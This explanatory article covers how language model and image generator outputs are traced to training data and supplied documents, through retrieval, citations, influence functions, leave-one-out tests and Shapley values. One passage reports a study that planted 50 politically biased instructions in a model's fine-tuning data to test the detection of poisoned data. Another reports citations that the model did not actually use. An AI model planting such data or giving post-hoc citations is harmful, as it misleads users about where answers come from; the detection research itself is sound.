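# Tracing Language Model Answers to Training Data and Source Documents

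## What it means to trace an answer to its sources

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. Developers train it on an enormous collection of documents, and many products also give it more documents when a user asks a question. Tracing an answer to its sources means working out which of these documents the answer came from, and in what sense it came from them.

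Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* that two research fields use the word "attribution" for separate techniques. One field builds systems that find documents to support an answer. The other estimates which training documents led a model to give the answer. Someone who drafts a legal document with a language model may need both. The draft has to follow local law, wherever the model picked up its phrasing, and it may also matter whose documents the draft borrows from.

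The running example is a factual question, "What is the diameter of the moon?", with the answer "3,475 kilometers". Suppose two people ask it and both get this answer. One asks a model without supplying any documents, so the answer has to come from the trained model alone (open-ended generation). The other is a teacher who has uploaded twenty files on astronomy to an assistant with instructions to answer only from those files (a grounded system).

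### From documents to weights

Before training begins, software cuts the documents into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. If it gave a low probability to the token that actually follows, the loss, a measure of error, is high. The training program then calculates the gradient: for each of the model's weights (the adjustable numbers, usually billions of them, that fix what the model puts out), how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. It shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss and goes on to the next batch of text. In the simplest version of the procedure the finished weights are

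θ = θ₀ − η (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)

where θ₀ stands for the random starting values, η for the size of a step, and g₁ to g_N for the gradients on the N batches. The program keeps the running total and discards the terms. Even a saved copy of every term would not be a proper ledger, because each gradient depends on where the weights stood at that moment, and so on all the text that came before.

The scale of the training data makes tracing harder. The Allen Institute for AI, a research institute that publishes its training data, makes the OLMo models. One of them, OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, was trained on 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, according to *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025). The model has about 32 billion weights, so there are roughly 140 training tokens for each weight. A model's weights, also called parameters, "do not link back to the training data by default",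 according to *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the origins of training data.

Pang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Sourcing*, put everything an answer depends on into one expression, P(y | x, E, M, T, θ). This is the probability of the answer y, given the question x, any external text E supplied with it, the model M, the training set T and the weights θ. When nobody supplies documents, E is empty. T affects the answer only through θ, so deleting every copy of the training set after training would leave the model's answer probabilities unchanged. The training documents still affected the answer, which is what training-data influence means, but the finished model contains no pointer back to them.

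### From documents to context

Hohensinner and colleagues distinguish training data, which changes a model's weights, from text that arrives with a question, which does not. The teacher's twenty files are the second kind. They can affect the answer only by being included in the context, which is all the text the model receives when it answers.

Usually only parts of the documents enter the model's context. OpenAI's developer guide *Retrieval* describes the usual steps. Software first splits each file into chunks of 800 tokens, each overlapping the next by 400. It then computes an embedding for each chunk, a list of numbers designed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question comes in, the software computes its embedding too, ranks the chunks by how close their embeddings are to it, and returns the best ones, ten at most by default, each with a score and file name.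 The developer's program puts these chunks in the context with the question, and the model writes an answer.

If each of the teacher's twenty files is 4,000 tokens long, the default settings split each one into nine chunks, for a total of 180. An assistant limited to these files receives only the ten chunks that the search ranks highest. If the chunk containing the right passage ranks eleventh, the model answers without it.

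Ranking by meaning can find passages that a search for shared words would miss. OpenAI illustrates this with the question "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969 scores 0% on shared keywords but 65% on similarity of meaning, while a sentence about eating a moon cake scores 40% on keywords and 28% on meaning.

Google describes the same order of steps for NotebookLM, an assistant that answers from a user's own uploads. Google renamed it in July 2026 (*NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook*, 2026). According to Google's *Frequently asked questions*, a notebook holds up to 50 sources, and the assistant retrieves the most relevant information before it composes a response. Google also says the assistant gives no answer if the sources do not contain one, but this is the company's description of its own product, not a test result.

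Citations are a further step that the developer has to request. Anthropic's *Citations*, the corresponding guide for the Claude models, describes one way to produce them. Software splits each document into sentences. The model writes its answer with citations in a fixed format, and the software converts each citation into the quoted words, the document's number and the words' position in it. In Anthropic's sample, the document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue.", and the answer "green" has a citation to characters 0 to 20 of document 0. Anyone who has the document can look up the passage and judge whether it supports the answer.

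### Support, text match and dependence

The question "where did this answer come from?" can mean three different things, and each can have a different answer. A document *supports* an answer if the answer's claims appear in it or follow from it. There is a *text match* if words of the answer also occur in the document. The answer *depends* on the document if the answer would have been different without the document.

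The teacher's files can show how these differ. Suppose one file contains the sentence "The Moon is 3,475 kilometres across." It supports the answer, and the figure matches. Another file gives only the Moon's radius, 1,737.5 kilometres. It supports the answer just as well, since doubling the radius gives the diameter, but it doesn't contain the string "3,475". In a third file, a travel diary about a trip to an observatory, a lorry covers 3,475 kilometres. The figure matches exactly, but the diary doesn't support the answer at all.

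To find out whether the answer depended on a particular file, the teacher would have to remove that file and ask again, because reading alone can't show this. If the figure stays the same, the answer did not depend on that file, at least while the other nineteen were available.

An answer can also depend on a source that neither supports it nor contains matching text. Suppose that the only file with the Moon's diameter gives it as 2,159 miles, and that the model makes a mistake in the conversion and answers "3,574 kilometres". The wrong answer depends on the file, because without it the model would have had no miles to convert, but the file neither contains nor supports the figure 3,574. *ContextCite* (2024), which presents a method for tracing answers to supplied text, separates "contributive" sources, which cause a statement, from "corroborative" ones, which support or imply it. When a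 model has misread a passage, a search for corroborative sources may find nothing, while a contributive method would find the misread passage, which is the one needed to repair the system.

Worledge and colleagues define the three notions exactly. A source supports an answer if the answer, read in light of the question, logically follows from the source, a relation called textual entailment. The exact-match test returns 1 if the answer appears word for word in the source and 0 otherwise. For dependence on a training document *s*, they compare the model trained on the whole data set with a model trained on everything except *s*. The resulting change in the output is the leave-one-out effect. In the Moon example, *s* counts as a contributor if the model trained without it answers "At least 3,000 kilometers", but not if that model answers "3,475,000 meters", which makes the same claim as the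 original answer. An alternative definition uses the change in the loss on the original answer, whether or not the wording changes. Most attribution methods, which rank training items by their estimated influence, estimate the effect on the loss, so a high score does not necessarily mean that removing the item would have changed the answer.

Worledge and colleagues questionably class exact match as a kind of corroboration, alongside paraphrase and entailment. This may be harmless for a long, distinctive sentence, but not for a short answer such as a number, as the example of the lorry's mileage shows. Liu and colleagues, whose OLMoTrace system finds verbatim matches between an answer and the training data, are stricter. They say users should not treat the matching documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it.

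Support is also the same whichever model wrote the answer. Worledge and colleagues note that if another model produced the same words, the same documents would corroborate them. The teacher's sentence about the Moon therefore supports the answer of the model that received no files. Dependence concerns how a particular model arrived at a particular answer, so establishing it requires an experiment or an estimate of the experiment's result.

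### What each answer leaves behind

How far anyone can reconstruct either answer depends on the records that survive, and on who holds them.

| Record | Model with no documents | Assistant with twenty files | Who can normally inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The question and the operator's standing instructions | The same, plus the retrieved passages | The user sees the question; the operator of the service can see the rest |
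| Document set | None | The twenty files | The teacher |
| Retrieved passages | None | Up to ten chunks, with scores and file names | The assistant's developer, sometimes only on request; the user usually sees citations |
| Model version | One snapshot of the weights | One snapshot of the weights | The provider; the user often sees only a product name |
| Random seed | The starting point for the random choice of tokens | The same | The provider; a developer only where the interface offers it |
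| Training corpus | Often billions of documents | Often billions of documents | The model's developer; the public, for a few open models |

The retrieved passages listed in the table are not always returned by default. OpenAI's *File search*, the guide to a ready-made retrieval tool, says that the tool leaves out the search results unless the developer requests them. In the guide's sample response to the question "What is deep research by OpenAI?", the record contains the search query (shortened to "What is deep research?"), an empty field for the search results, and four citations. All four citations name the same PDF, and none identifies a passage in it. Anthropic's format includes the quoted words and their character positions, so a reader can check far more.

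A product name does not reliably identify a model version. In an entry for 24 November in its *Changelog* (2026), OpenAI announces a new snapshot behind the name "chat-latest" and says that the snapshot will change regularly. Someone who repeats the Moon question under that name a month later may be using a model with different weights.

The random seed matters because a model normally picks each token at random from the likely candidates, favoring the more probable ones, and the seed fixes those picks. OpenAI has offered developers a seed setting, along with a code that identifies the configuration of its servers. If the seed, the other settings and the code all match, outputs will "mostly be identical", but the company does not guarantee it. OpenAI may be phasing out the seed setting, though the evidence is weak. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a post on OpenAI's forum,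 a single user reports that one interface marks the setting as deprecated and another lacks it. Without the setting, it would be harder to test whether an answer depends on a particular file. If the answer varies from one run to the next anyway, a change after the file is removed may be chance, so the tester has to repeat the question many times with the file and without it.

Most outsiders cannot get access to the training corpus. Hohensinner and colleagues observe that major developers keep the origins of their data secret. Even an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, may have a secret corpus. The person who asked the model without documents can then inspect little besides the prompt, which contains nothing about the Moon except the question.

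### Training influence in a grounded answer

The teacher is better off because she has passages to check, but her assistant's answer also came from trained weights. In Pang and colleagues' expression, supplying files fills in E and leaves T and θ unchanged. The weights determine how the model interprets the retrieved passages, and they very probably already encode the diameter of the Moon. OpenAI accurately describes uploaded files as a way to "augment the models' inherent knowledge", since the files add to what the model learned in training and do not replace it.

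*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the technical name for the arrangement the teacher is using.) Asked "What is the capital of Germany?", the model answers "Berlin" and cites two documents. One contains the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin". The other only praises Berlin's nightlife, so any reader can see that citing it is a mistake. The correct citation is harder to interpret. The model may have taken the answer from that document, or it may have had the answer from training and then attached a passage that agreed. The output is the same in both cases.

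*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes the same possibility, a citation that is plausible or even correct but had no part in producing the statement. In a small study, *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) found that roughly one in seven citations on Wikipedia-based questions lacked citation faithfulness, meaning that the claim did not depend on the cited passage. One should expect this most often with famous facts. If the teacher asked for the date of her own school's observatory visit, which appears only in her files, a correct answer would be much less likely to come from training.

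### Kinds of evidence

The method closest to the definition of dependence is to remove documents from the training data, retrain the model and compare the answers. Each comparison requires a new training run, so much of the work relies on influence functions, which estimate the result from gradients without retraining. If the developer has published the training corpus, anyone with the right index can search all of it for text that matches an answer. Otherwise, outsiders have to rely on the model's behaviour, such as whether it can reproduce a given passage word for word.

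For supplied documents, the removal test takes only another query, so experimenters can alter or delete passages and see how the answer and its citations change. Audits of deployed products mostly check whether the cited pages support the claims, which doesn't require access to the model. Users can also ask a model where it got an answer, but the reply is more generated text and also has to be checked. A few developers have instead built models that record their sources from the start.

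## Why an output may have no single source in the training data

Suppose the person who asked for the Moon's diameter without supplying documents had the whole training corpus and unlimited computing power. She could measure the leave-one-out effect of each document by retraining the model without it. She might still find no source for the answer, because all of those effects can be close to zero even when the model learned the answer only from the corpus.

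### The leave-one-out effect and the influence function

Write θ for the weights of the model trained on all n items, and θ₋z for the weights after training without item z. Let q be the question together with the answer that the model gave, and L(θ; q) the loss on it. The leave-one-out effect of z on q is

LOO(z, q) = L(θ₋z; q) − L(θ; q)

A positive value means that the answer becomes less probable without z, so z supported it. Computing this value for all n items takes n more training runs. If the items are documents, n would be 3.2 billion for OLMo-2-32B-Instruct.

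The influence function estimates the effect from the finished model alone. Statisticians developed it in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought it into machine learning in 2017. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the full derivation, which begins by turning removal into a sliding scale. Add z to the training objective a second time, with weight ε:

θ(ε) = the θ that minimises (1/n) Σᵢ L(θ; zᵢ) + ε L(θ; z)

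The training objective is unchanged at ε = 0, while at ε = −1/n the extra term cancels z's share of the sum, which is equivalent to removing z from the training data.

Now follow the weights. At a minimum the slope of the objective is zero, and it has to stay zero as ε moves. Differentiating that condition at ε = 0 gives

H · dθ/dε + ∇L(θ; z) = 0, and so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(θ; z)

Here ∇L(θ; z) is the gradient of the loss on z. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which measures how sharply that loss curves in each direction.

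It remains to follow the shift in the weights to the output. A small shift changes the loss on q by the shift times the gradient on q. Multiplying by −1/n, the distance on the scale from "present" to "absent", gives

LOO(z, q) ≈ (1/n) ∇L(θ; q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ; z)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The training gradient, ∇L(θ; z), is the pull that z exerts on the weights. The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, converts that pull into a change in the weights. The change is small in directions where the loss curves steeply, because moving the weights there would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the data, and large in directions where the loss is nearly flat. The query gradient, ∇L(θ; q), measures how sensitive the answer is to movement in each direction. An item therefore scores high if it moves the weights that the answer depends on, regardless of its topic.

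An invented example shows how close the estimate can come to the true effect of removing a document. The "model" is a single number that minimises half the mean squared error on ten documents' figures for the Moon's diameter, so it equals their mean. Nine documents give 3,475 kilometres and one has a misprint, 3,375, so the mean is 3,465. Removing the misprinted document raises the mean by 10. The Hessian is 1 and the gradient for that document is 3,465 − 3,375 = 90, so the formula, which divides by the number of documents, predicts a rise of 90/10 = 9. With 1,000 documents and one misprint, the true rise is 0.1 and the predicted rise is 0.0999.

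### Assumptions that neural networks break

The example works because its loss is bowl-shaped. The derivation assumes that the training loss has a single lowest point, that the Hessian is invertible there, and that training has reached that point. Neural networks usually meet none of these conditions.

A network with more weights than it needs can reach the same low loss in many ways, so the weights can move in some directions without changing the training loss. The Hessian then has no inverse, because computing one would require dividing by the curvature in those directions, which is zero. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adds that without a unique optimum, there is no unique response to a removal for the formula to estimate. Developers also tend to stop training before the minimum, partly to save money and partly to avoid overfitting (fitting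 the training data so closely that performance on new data gets worse).

Practitioners usually repair the formula by replacing the Hessian with a related matrix that has no negative curvature and adding a small constant λ, called damping, to its diagonal so that an inverse exists. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) shows that the repaired formula estimates what the paper calls the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). The PBRF describes where the finished model's weights settle when its loss on z is raised, with penalties for changing its predictions on the training data and for moving its weights. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the repaired formula as the exact influence on this other objective. It is exact only for an infinitesimal change in the weight of z, and remains an approximation for removing z entirely.

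Bae and colleagues tested the difference by deleting 20 random training items, one at a time, from networks that classify handwritten digits. For each deletion, they compared the influence estimate of the change in test loss with the change measured in three ways: after retraining from the original starting weights, after continuing training from the finished weights, and under the PBRF. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

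| Network | Trained again from the start | Continued from the finished weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The estimates matched retraining well for logistic regression, a simple model with a bowl-shaped loss. For a small language model, the largest part of the mismatch came from stopping training early. Bae and colleagues argue that this can count in favour of influence functions, because retraining also changes a network by training it for longer, and people asking about the training example z don't want to measure that effect.

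The argument is reasonable for finding mislabelled images, one of the uses they have in mind, but weaker for tracing an answer. Worledge and colleagues define dependence by comparing two models, each trained on a different corpus, and the left-hand column of the table is closer to that comparison. A high correlation with the PBRF shows that the formula predicts a local adjustment of the existing model, but it doesn't show what a model trained without the document would have answered.

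Influence functions can be partly justified without assuming a bowl-shaped loss. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) starts from unrolled differentiation, which follows the effect of reweighting an item through every update of training. It proves that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate this method when training runs long enough. This may help explain why the scores are often useful although the textbook derivation fails. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the inverse by averaging over many settings of the weights near the finished ones. It scales this approach to models of about 3 billion weights and to 50 million tokens, far less than a full training corpus.

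### A removal has a distribution of effects

Randomness in training may also explain the low correlations with retraining. Two training runs on the same data produce different models if they use different random starting weights or a different order of items. The result of a single retraining without z therefore reflects both the removal of z and chance, and even a perfect estimate of z's effect would still correlate poorly with it.

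Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured how much chance affects attribution. They used tiny image sets so they could remove each training item in turn, and compared 50 saved models trained with the item against 50 trained without it. For each pair of a training image and a test image, they computed a p-value, the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the true average effect were zero. On 500 everyday photographs, the p-values averaged 0.69 when the starting weights varied and 0.49 when only the order of the data varied. On 150 handwritten digits, the averages were 0.33 and 0.03. A few pairs showed effects well above the noise, and Nguyen and colleagues advise trusting attribution scores only for such pairs. Their test counts all 2,500 pairings of the models as separate observations, which makes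 the p-values too small, so the noise may be worse than they report. The networks were also very small, so the figures shouldn't be carried over to a large language model.

Averaging over runs reduces the noise but requires training many models. *LoRIF* (2026) measured the leave-one-out effects of only 50 items on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. For each of 50 random seeds, it trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each left out a different item, for a total of 2,550 runs. All runs with the same seed shared their starting weights and data order, to cancel out as much of the randomness as possible.

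An average can also hide a training item's effect. Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose comparing the whole distribution of outputs with and without the item, for instance by the change in mean or variance, or by the Wasserstein distance (roughly, how far one distribution must move to become the other). In a toy problem of fitting a curve to points, removing one point shifted the average prediction most. Removing its neighbour shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run. Which point was more influential therefore depends on whether one measures the shift in the average or the change in variability.

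*F-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with two harmful training items. Removing the first raises a model's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points every time, while removing the second raises it by 1 point but only in one run out of ten, so the average gain is the same. Removing the first is probably better for someone who can retrain only once. But someone who trains twenty models and keeps the best has an 88% chance of gaining the full point by removing the second.

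Their solution is to treat influence as a hypothesis test. Imagine an examiner who receives the loss of one model on the query and has to decide whether training included a certain set of items. The examiner can report a removal that didn't happen, with probability α, or miss one that did, with probability β. The lowest β attainable for each α forms a trade-off curve, and this curve describes the influence of the set. If the losses with and without the set form two bell curves of equal width, one number fixes the whole trade-off:

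μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so μ is the distance between the centres of the two bell curves. If μ is 0, an examiner who accepts a 5% false alarm rate detects only 5% of removals, which is no better than guessing. At μ = 1 the detection rate is 26%, and at μ = 3 it is 91%. Panda and colleagues prove that a long sequence of similar small steps, such as training, approaches the bell-curve case, much as sums of many random numbers approach a bell curve. In that limit the items can be ranked by μ, but an actual training run may not be close to it.

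Running the imagined test would take hundreds of retrainings, so f-INE uses a single training run instead. At each of many checkpoints, it compares the query's gradient with the gradients of a random batch that includes the suspected items, then with those of a batch that excludes them. One experiment added 50 instructions biased against Joe Biden to the fine-tuning data of Llama-3.1-8B. More than 60% of the planted instructions appeared in the top fifth of f-INE's ranking, against 44% for LESS, an established method that uses only the average similarity. f-INE's scores also varied less between runs. This is good evidence that f-INE helps to find planted data. But both batches go through a model that has already trained on the suspected items, so μ in practice measures how much the items stand out during training, and a model trained without them might differ by more or less than that.

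### Twenty documents with the same fact

Even with unlimited computation and effects averaged exactly over all seeds, individual documents can have almost no effect because the training data is redundant.

Suppose, for illustration, that each document giving the Moon's diameter has a 0.3 chance of teaching the model the fact, independently of the others. The model fails to learn the fact only if every document fails to teach it, so with n documents it recalls the fact with probability 1 − 0.7ⁿ.

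| Documents with the fact | Recall | Drop if one goes | Drop if all go | Equal share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.255 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.999 | 0.0003 | 0.999 | 0.05 |

When twenty training documents contain the answer, the model will almost certainly recall it, and removing any one document makes no noticeable difference. Removing ten of them lowers recall by less than 0.03, but removing the other ten as well lowers it by a further 0.97.

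The individual effects of removing documents don't add up to the effect of removing the whole group. Twenty drops of about 0.0003 sum to about 0.007, but the true drop from removing all twenty is 0.999. Influence functions have the same problem because they extrapolate in a straight line, so their estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for its members. Bae and colleagues found that the error from this extrapolation rises sharply as more items are removed. The sum can also be too large. If the model can work out the diameter only by combining a document that gives it in miles with another that gives the conversion factor, removing either one prevents the model from answering, and the individual effects add up to twice the effect of removing both.

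Real documents do not contribute independent amounts of 0.3, but other work supports the same conclusion. Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, analyse an idealised case in which training items fall into groups of interchangeable members, and a model can learn everything a group offers from any one member. The leave-one-out effect of every item is then exactly zero once each group has at least two members. Bai and Zhi don't claim that real data fit this case exactly, but they argue more generally that an item's value depends on which other items are present. For language models, *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) found that most training examples had little influence on any test example, apparently because the models learn patterns that many examples share. Training examples with rare information were the exception, and some test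 examples were strongly influenced by one or a few training examples. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) makes a similar point about near-copies of a text, which can reduce the text's own measured effect when they are in the data.

Whether an answer has a single source depends heavily on how common its content is in the training data. The Moon's diameter appears in thousands of places, while a fact reported by only one local newspaper is close to the case in the first row of the table.

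### Sharing the credit

If removing one document gives 0.0003 and removing all gives 0.999, one may want a number for each document that respects the total. The Shapley value, from game theory, provides one. Add the documents to the training set one at a time in random order, and credit each with the rise in recall when it joins. A document's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. In the form that *Threshold KNN-Shapley* (2023) gives, the value of item z among N items is

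φ(z) = (1/N) Σ_S [v(S ∪ {z}) − v(S)] / C(N−1, |S|)

where S runs over every set of the other items, v(S) is the performance of a model trained on S, and C(N−1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. In the Moon example the first document to join earns 0.30 and the twentieth earns 0.0003. Every document is equally likely to occupy each place, so each receives 0.999/20, or about 0.05. The leave-one-out effect is the credit a document would get if it always joined last.

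Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, introduced the Shapley value as a measure for training data and justified it by three fairness conditions. An item that never changes performance has a value of zero. Two items that always change performance by the same amount have the same value. If performance is a sum of separate scores, an item's value is the sum of its values on each score. They write that the leave-one-out effect fails these conditions and that only the Shapley value, up to a constant factor, meets them.

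This is wrong as stated, because the leave-one-out effect also meets the three conditions. For example, if an item never changes performance, removing it from the full set changes nothing, so its leave-one-out effect is zero. The leave-one-out effect fails a fourth condition listed in *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* (2020), efficiency, which requires the values to add up to the performance of the whole set. Without efficiency, the conditions allow a whole family of measures, the semivalues, which *Data Banzhaf* (2022) notes are not unique. The case for Shapley shares therefore depends on wanting to divide up a total. That makes sense when there is money to distribute, but it is less obviously relevant to finding out where an answer came from.

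An equal share also doesn't identify the origin. Suppose that nineteen of the twenty documents copied the figure from the twentieth, an encyclopaedia. By symmetry, the encyclopaedia still gets 0.05 and the copies get 0.95 between them. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) criticises this result because a data seller could claim half the value of a collection by duplicating it. The paper proposes a method that accounts for which data derive from which, but that information has to come from outside the model.

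Shapley values also take a lot of computation to calculate. An exact calculation for twenty documents requires training over a million models, one for each of the 2²⁰ subsets. Ghorbani and Zou approximate the values by adding training items in random orders and stopping each pass once further items hardly change performance.

### Different corpora, the same answer

People who call an answer untraceable may mean several things. One is that the influence of the training data on the answer is hard to compute. In that case the influence has a definite value, and better approximations or more computing power bring estimates closer to it. For a model with 32 billion weights, the Hessian has about 10²¹ entries, so approximate methods such as EK-FAC and TRAK use compressed substitutes for it.

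The influence on an output may be spread over many training documents. If each document's influence is 0.0003, for example, more computing power will not reveal a single source, because 0.0003 is already the correct value. Measuring the combined influence of groups of documents does help.

Finally, the question of which documents an answer came from may itself have no unique answer. If the twenty Moon documents were divided between two corpora, ten in each, a model trained on either corpus would give the correct diameter with probability 0.97, so nobody could tell from the answer alone which corpus the model had. Some ambiguity remains even when the corpus is known. With all twenty documents present, any ten would have been enough to give the answer with probability 0.97, and there are 184,756 ways of choosing ten. It is therefore impossible to single out the ten that the answer came from,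 although what the model would have answered without a particular ten is still well defined, at least as a probability.

Some experimental evidence suggests that different corpora can produce the same factual answers, though it is hard to interpret. Sindlinger and colleagues trained a small model on Wikipedia and tested it on 3,221 facts, each a relation between two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. It had learned 20.5% of them, about 660. They then deleted every sentence they could find that mentioned both entities of a fact, as well as sentences that mentioned only the less common entity, and trained a second model. The second model failed to learn 261 of the 660 facts but still learned about 400, even without the sentences that most obviously taught them.

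Redundancy is one explanation, since the remaining text may have supported the facts indirectly. But the filter could have missed sentences that referred to an entity by an unusual name. The test was also multiple choice, and the second model got about 160 facts right that the first got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to the removal of competing answers. For example, a model may be more likely to choose Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic if Warsaw is not in the data. Each model had only one seed, so some of the gains and losses may also be due to chance.

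Grammar provides a clearer example. Sindlinger and colleagues cite an experiment in which Misra and Mahowald removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from a training corpus. The models still learned the construction from related ones. But in another experiment, models trained on invented words only in indirect contexts failed to generalise. Indirect evidence can apparently replace direct evidence in some cases, but it may not always do so.

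### When no single document mattered

In the example with twenty documents, removing any one of them makes no difference to the answer about the Moon, but if all twenty are removed, the model doesn't know the answer. A developer could therefore run every leave-one-out test and truthfully report that no single document made a difference. This wouldn't show that the training data made no difference, because each test removes only one document.

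If removing any single document leaves a model's answer unchanged (a leave-one-out effect of zero), the documents may be redundant, or the answer may not depend on them at all. For example, a model asked a yes-or-no question may simply tend to say yes, in which case removing all the documents on the subject wouldn't change the answer either. Distinguishing these cases requires removing the documents as a group.

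Often, it has not been established that no single document affected the output. A high p-value means that the noise was too great to detect an effect, which is weaker than showing that there was none. An influence score near zero may result from the approximations used to compute it. Rankings mislead in the opposite way, because some document always comes first, even if removing it would lower recall by only 0.0003.

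There are far too many possible groups of documents to test them all, so the experimenter needs a hypothesis about which documents matter, such as all those that give the Moon's diameter or all those from one publisher. A negative result can be misleading if the search for those documents missed some. If the search finds fifteen of the twenty documents and misses five that give the diameter in miles, recall after the removal is still 0.83, and the experimenter may conclude that documents about the Moon's diameter had little effect on the answer.

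## Experiments that remove training data and train again

Retraining a model without part of its data is the most direct test of whether its answers depend on that data. Because each training run is expensive, researchers have used small models, tested only a few removals, or looked for ways to avoid retraining.

### Image generators with removable parts

In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) avoided most of the retraining by changing how the model is built. They studied diffusion models, which many AI image generators use. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps until an image remains.

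In ordinary training, every item can affect every weight, so nobody can remove one item's influence from the finished model. Dai and Gifford instead built each generator as an ensemble of separate diffusion models, an approach from their earlier *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024). Each component trains on a different selection of the data, and the ensemble averages the components' predictions at every step. To see what the generator would have produced without a certain painting, the experimenter switches off the components trained on it and runs the others with the same random noise and prompt.

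It is difficult to remove one picture without also losing others. Suppose there are four components, and each of six pictures goes to a different pair. If picture A goes to components 1 and 2, switching off both removes A completely. Every other picture goes to at least one of components 3 and 4, which are still running. The number of possible combinations grows quickly. With 20 components and ten for each picture, there are 184,756 combinations, more than the number of images in the study's largest training set.

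Removing each of the N items in turn gives N alternative versions y₁ to y_N of a generated image y. Dai and Gifford define the counterfactual radius as the distance from the original to the most different alternative:

CR(y) = maxᵢ d(y, yᵢ)

The distance d is the difference between two images in either pixels or content. OpenCLIP, a model that assigns similar lists of numbers to images with similar content, estimates the difference in content. A small radius means that no single removal changed the image much.

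Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections, which include handwritten digits, clothing, faces and artworks. The average radius shrinks as the training set grows, a pattern they call attribution decay. The decline roughly follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in the number of images divides the radius by about the same factor. On a logarithmic scale, the size of the training set accounts for 85% of the variation in the average radius when the radius is measured in pixels, but only 59% when it is measured by content. The decline is more striking because the radius is a maximum, and a larger training set offers more chances of a large change.

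In six ensembles, the removed item was all the pictures of one person rather than a single image, and in two it was all the works of one artist. The radius was smaller for the largest training sets in these cases too. One ensemble trained on 1,336 artworks generated an image whose nearest match in the training data, judged by pixels, was *Man in Prayer*, a fifteenth-century painting by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Without Campin's works, the ensemble produced a significantly different image. For an image from an ensemble trained on 50,000 artworks, the nearest match was a view of Castel Gandolfo by Thomas Jones, and removing all of Jones's works left the image largely unchanged.

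The radius may shrink as the training set grows because a single picture makes up a smaller share of a larger set. To test this, Dai and Gifford divided the collection of handwritten digits into 96 groups and removed one group at a time, so that each removal took out about the same share of the data, roughly 3 images out of 256 or 85 out of 8,192. The radius still shrank as the training set grew. It also shrank when the generators took text prompts, and when the ensembles for small and large training sets went through their data the same number of times.

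They also checked the result by ordinary retraining. They trained one conventional model on 256 digits and another on 1,024, then a further 1,280 models that each lacked one image. The radii were again smaller for the larger set. This shows that, for very small training sets, the average radius declines under both methods as the set grows. The image-licensing specialist Paul Melcher goes further than this evidence supports in Kaptur's *Can AI images be traced back to their sources*, where he describes it as confirmation that switching off components gives the same answer as retraining. An ensemble may depend less on any one picture than a conventional model does, because only some of its components ever train on that picture. In *When AI art has no author* (2026), MIT's announcement of the study, Gifford calls the method exact. This is true of the ensembles, since the remaining components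 have not trained on the removed item. Commercial generators without removable components do not allow the same test.

### How much change counts as none

How often an image is "unattributable" depends on how much change one ignores. Two images with continuous pixel values are almost never identical, so Dai and Gifford also trained an ensemble on digits whose pixels were either black or white. Of the 3,731 images it generated, 14 (about 0.4%) stayed exactly the same whichever training item they removed. For the other ensembles, they only require images to be similar, not identical, and treat attributability as a matter of degree.

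The experiments don't support the claim in Gizmodo's *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI* that the outputs are "completely" unattributable, and that one that looks exactly like an artist's work would remain the same if that work were removed. Dai and Gifford warn that a generator trained on a vast amount of data can still produce an attributable image. They cite earlier work in which commercial-scale models, trained on about a billion images, generated near-copies of training images at a rate of around one in a million. If the copied image occurs only once in the training data, removing it would very probably change the output. The average radius is a poor guide to these rare cases.

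A billion images is also about 6,000 times the size of the largest training set in the study. Given the downward trend, single images probably have very little effect on a commercial generator in most cases, but Dai and Gifford are extrapolating when they call attribution "practically impossible" for such models.

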